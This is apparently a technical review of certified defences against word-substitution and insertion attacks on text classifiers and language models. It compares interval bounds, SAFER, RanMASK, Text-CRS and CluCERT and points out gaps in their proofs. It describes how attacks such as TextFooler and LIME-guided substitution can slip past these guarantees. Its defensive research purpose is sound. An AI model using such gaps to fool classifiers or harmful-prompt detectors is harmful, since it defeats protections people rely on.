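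EDIT's developers also tested texts that an attacker had prepared on a different model. On AG News, 42% of the texts that BAE made to fool BERT also fooled RoBERTa. EDIT flagged 49% of all the BAE texts, and its developers report that only 6% succeeded after its defence. If EDIT had flagged texts that fooled RoBERTa as often as those that didn't, about 21% would have escaped detection. Either it flagged the successful texts much more often, or texts it repaired were also counted as failed attacks. PWWS and TextFooler transferred at most 14% of the time, and at most 4% of their texts succeeded after EDIT's defence, so the change of model stopped many more of these texts than EDIT did.

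## Can resistance to word substitution be guaranteed?

Resistance can be guaranteed, but only against changes from a set that the developer specifies in advance. The guarantee covers every attack within that set, whether the attacker ranks words with LIME, by deletion or at random, so it applies to explanation-guided attacks without separate tests. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) certified in *SAFER* that a BERT classifier would label 87.35% of IMDB reviews correctly whichever listed synonyms an attacker used. Guarantees against arbitrary replacement words cover only a few words per text, and there is still little evidence for large language models.

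The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed change alters the label. This may understate the model's robustness, because a text can be safe even if the proof fails. Measuring accuracy under an attack may instead overstate robustness, since a better attack might lower the accuracy further.

### Interval bounds

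Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, used interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each part of the network could take. If $S(x_i)$ is the set of allowed replacements for word $x_i$, including the word itself, and $v(w)_j$ is coordinate $j$ of the vector for word $w$, the input ranges run from

$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x_i)} v(w)_j \quad \text{to} \quad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x_i)} v(w)_j$$

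Each layer turns these ranges into ranges for its own outputs. If the correct label still has the highest score in the worst case after the final layer, no combination of the replacements can change the prediction.

The ranges are usually too wide. Suppose a word and its only synonym have the vectors (0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4), and the next layer computes twice the first coordinate minus the second. The true results are 0.3 and 0.6. Interval bounds treat the coordinates as independent, so they give a range from 0 to 0.9, which is three times as wide as the range from 0.3 to 0.6. Later layers can widen it further.

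Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep its ranges narrow, by minimising a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. These are their results for a CNN on IMDB:

| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered texts added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

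With interval training, the two measures are less than a point apart, so a stronger attack could hardly do better. However, interval training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%, and each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as usual. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

The guarantee covers at most eight neighbours per word in counter-fitted vectors, and a language model removes the ones that fit the sentence badly. LimeAttack considers 50 neighbours, so it can use words that the guarantee does not cover.

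A simpler defence would be to give all neighbouring words the same vector, so that swapping them had no effect. But Jia and colleagues found that chains of neighbours would then merge 19,122 of 50,000 words into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) applied the same technique to character changes as well as synonym substitutions. The technique does not extend well to deep models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds give no usable result for BERT because the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers.

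### Voting over random synonyms

Randomised smoothing makes many random variants of a text, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. It does not require analysing the network's internal computations. Changing a few words of the original text changes the mix of variants only slightly, so it can change each label's share of the variants by only a limited amount.

SAFER makes its variants by replacing each word with a random member of a set of related words. Write $P(x)$ for the set belonging to word $x$. If an attacker changes "film" to "movie", the variants now draw from $P(\text{movie})$, which shares most of its members with $P(\text{film})$. For a text of $n$ words, the share of votes for any label can change by at most

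$$q = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \frac{|P(x_i) \cap P(x')|}{|P(x_i)|}$$

The prediction is safe if the winning label leads the runner-up by more than $2q$. With two replaceable words and an overlap of 95% for each, $q = 1 - 0.95^2 = 0.0975$, so the lead must exceed 19.5 percentage points.

This looks hopeless for a 215-word review, where the average overlap would have to be about 99.7%. It works because SAFER gives a small group of linked synonyms one shared set. Swapping words within such a group doesn't change the variants at all. Larger sets let more groups fit in whole, but they also bring in less closely related words. The effect on a CNN for IMDB was:

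| Maximum size of each set | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Ye and colleagues used 100 by default. In their comparison, interval bounds certified 79.7% of reviews for a CNN, so most of SAFER's advantage comes from being able to use BERT. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, SAFER certified only 24.9%, compared with 14.0% for interval bounds.

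Ye and colleagues also say that their BERT classifier's accuracy under TextFooler must be at least 87.35%, compared with 20.1% for ordinary BERT. This follows only if TextFooler takes all its substitutes from SAFER's synonym list, which contains only words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. But the published version of TextFooler also accepts less similar words, as long as they score above 0.7.

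### Hiding words

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RanMASK, a method that works without the synonym list. RanMASK makes copies of the text, hides most of the words in each at random, classifies the copies, and takes the majority answer. If all the changed words are hidden, the copy is identical to a copy of the original with the same positions hidden, so the classifier must give the same answer.

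For a text of $h$ words with $k$ left visible, $d$ changed words are all hidden with probability

$$\binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

Take a 20-word review with four visible words. One changed word is hidden with probability 16/20, or 0.8. Two are both hidden with probability (16 × 15)/(20 × 19), or 0.632. The attacker can affect only the remaining copies, and in the worst case all of those switch to the wrong label. With two classes, the right label must keep more than half the votes:

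| Changed words | All hidden | Largest possible loss of votes | Share of votes needed before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | over 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0.368 | over 0.868 |
| 3 | 0.491 | 0.509 | impossible |

Hiding more words makes the guarantee stronger but the classification harder. Zeng and colleagues report these results for RoBERTa, where "words certified" is the number of changes that at least half the texts can withstand:

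| Words masked | AG News accuracy | Words certified | SST-2 accuracy | Words certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 91.2% | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 84.3% | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 81.4% | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 49.6% | none |

A reader can still tell what a news story is about when only one word in ten is visible, but whether a short film review is positive may depend on one word, such as "love", that is missing from most of the masked copies.

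The certified numbers are probably one too high. With 40% of the words masked, a changed word is visible in 60% of copies, which is enough to overturn any majority, so the method can't certify even one change at that rate. The printed procedure raises the number of changes until the test fails, then returns that number instead of the last one that passed. With this error corrected, the main results would be four certified words on AG News and one on SST-2. *MaskPure* (2024), which follows a similar procedure, reports one certified word with only 10% of the words masked, so it may contain the same error.

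A second problem matters especially for explanation-guided attacks. Zeng and colleagues use a less strict condition than the one in the worked example:

$$p - \beta\Delta > 0.5$$

Here $p$ is the right label's share of the votes, $\Delta$ is the share of copies in which at least one changed word is visible, and $\beta$ is the right label's share of the votes among those copies. The condition is valid if $\beta$ is computed for the words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues instead set $\beta$ equal to $p$, after checking that the two are close on average for randomly chosen words, but an attacker with a LIME ranking doesn't choose words at random.

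Suppose the classifier in the 20-word example outputs "positive" whenever its input includes "love", and 55% of the time when it doesn't. Then $p$ is 0.64, and the approximate test gives 0.64 − 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.512, which certifies the review against one change. If the attacker replaces "love" with a synonym that always makes the classifier output "negative", the positive share falls to 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 and the label flips. The strict test would not have certified the review, because 0.64 is below its threshold of 0.7. For an AG News story of average length, correcting both problems would reduce the guarantee from five words to roughly three. Zhu and colleagues' tests allowed LimeAttack to change up to four.

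A guarantee against any replacement word can also be too strong, because it covers changing "good" to "bad" as well as "good" to "fine". If a replacement reverses a review's correct label, the certified classifier will get the new review wrong. A good sentiment classifier shouldn't qualify for this guarantee on a review whose sentiment depends on one word.

RanMASK also helps, though less dependably, against ordinary attacks that change more words than it certifies. On AG News, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler from 15.8% to 55.1% with a majority vote, but only to 42.7% when it averaged the classifier's raw scores. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that random masking protected a model better with one masked copy than with more. It concludes that the randomness mostly disrupts the attack's search, an effect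 that a valid certificate doesn't depend on.

### Reordering, inserting and deleting

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, designed a different kind of random noise for each type of edit. For synonyms, their method picks close ones more often than distant ones. It shuffles words to cover reordering, and for deletions it combines shuffling with random removal of words. For insertions, it shuffles the text and adds random noise to the word vectors. These are the certified accuracies for BERT at the lowest noise level:

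| Dataset | SAFER, synonyms | Text-CRS, synonyms | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 92.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Amazon | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.8% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| IMDB | 86.4% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

The table gives no minimum size for the changes covered, so a certificate against a tiny change presumably counts as much as any other. This makes it less impressive that several of these figures match or exceed the undefended model's ordinary accuracy (93.7% on AG News).

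For synonyms, the size of a change is the sum of the replacements' ranks, so using a word's fourth-closest synonym adds 4. At the lowest noise level, the formula allows a total of at most about 89, even if every variant gets the right label. TextFooler changes about 13 words in an average IMDB review, so its replacements would have to have an average rank of about 7 or lower to stay within that limit. More noise allows larger changes but lowers accuracy. At the highest noise level, Text-CRS certified 78.8% of IMDB reviews against synonym substitution, compared with 84.0% for CISS, the method from *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*.

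The insertion guarantee is harder to interpret because it limits the distance between the new word's vector and the one it displaces at the end of the text, and this distance doesn't correspond to a fixed number of inserted words.

Random deletion gives a clearer guarantee against XAI-Attack's inserted words. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote over copies of a text, with each word independently having an 80% chance of deletion in each copy. An inserted word is deleted from 80% of the copies, and those copies are distributed exactly like copies of the original text. The right label therefore keeps at least 0.8 times its original share of the votes. If that original share was above 0.625, the label keeps its majority after any single insertion at any position. RanMASK's proof doesn't cover insertions because it assumes that the original and altered texts have the same length.

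### Cost and confidence

Smoothing needs far more computation than interval bounds, and its certificates are statistical:

| Method | Changes covered | Variants per certificate | Confidence per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | Listed replacements for every word | None | Certain |
| SAFER | Listed synonyms for every word | 5,000 | 99% |
| RanMASK | Any replacement of a few words | 5,000 | 95% |
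| Text-CRS | Four kinds of edit, within a distance | 100,000 | 99.9% |

If a developer certifies many texts at 95% confidence, sampling error alone could produce up to 50 wrong certificates in 1,000 tests. Higher confidence requires more variants or a larger lead. With SAFER's settings and two classes, the winning label must lead by an extra 4.6 points to allow for sampling error.

A developer could reduce the computation needed by using fewer variants for routine predictions and certifying only the important ones. A certificate for an incoming text is useful even if nobody has seen the original. If a review passes the strict test for one changed word, an attacker can't have flipped its label by changing just one word, since the certificate also covers changing that word back.

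### Large language models

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so in principle it works on a commercial language model. But certifying one text with 5,000 variants takes 5,000 queries, as many as LIME uses by default, which is slow on a service that limits calls. A model not trained on heavily masked text may also classify the variants badly.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, try to solve both problems:

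1. A language model keeps a fixed number of the text's most important words and drops the rest.
2. The method replaces random words in the shortened text with synonyms from WordNet and word vectors.
3. It groups the variants by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. The target model classifies those variants, and the majority label wins.

They report stronger guarantees and lower cost than earlier certified methods, in tests that include mathematical word problems and defence against harmful prompts.

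These guarantees may not cover an attack on the full text, because the certified number of changes refers to the shortened version. If one altered word makes the language model keep different words, a single change in the original can become several changes in the shortened version.

The synonyms cause another difficulty. RanMASK's proof works because hiding a changed word makes the copies of the original and altered texts identical. Wang and colleagues replace the hidden word with one of its synonyms, so an attacker's word can still influence the copy. Their bound includes a factor between 0 and 1 for how stable the replacements are, but a factor below 1 only makes certificates easier to obtain. Filtering the variants is a further complication, because altering the text may change which group is largest.

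Other recent work applies smoothing to different problems. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank documents, and *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the rate of random deletion adaptable. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* describes a 2023 method that uses random deletion to certify language models against inserted text and added suffixes. The method can cover very long suffixes, but its certified accuracy depends closely on how well its detector of harmful prompts classifies the original text.
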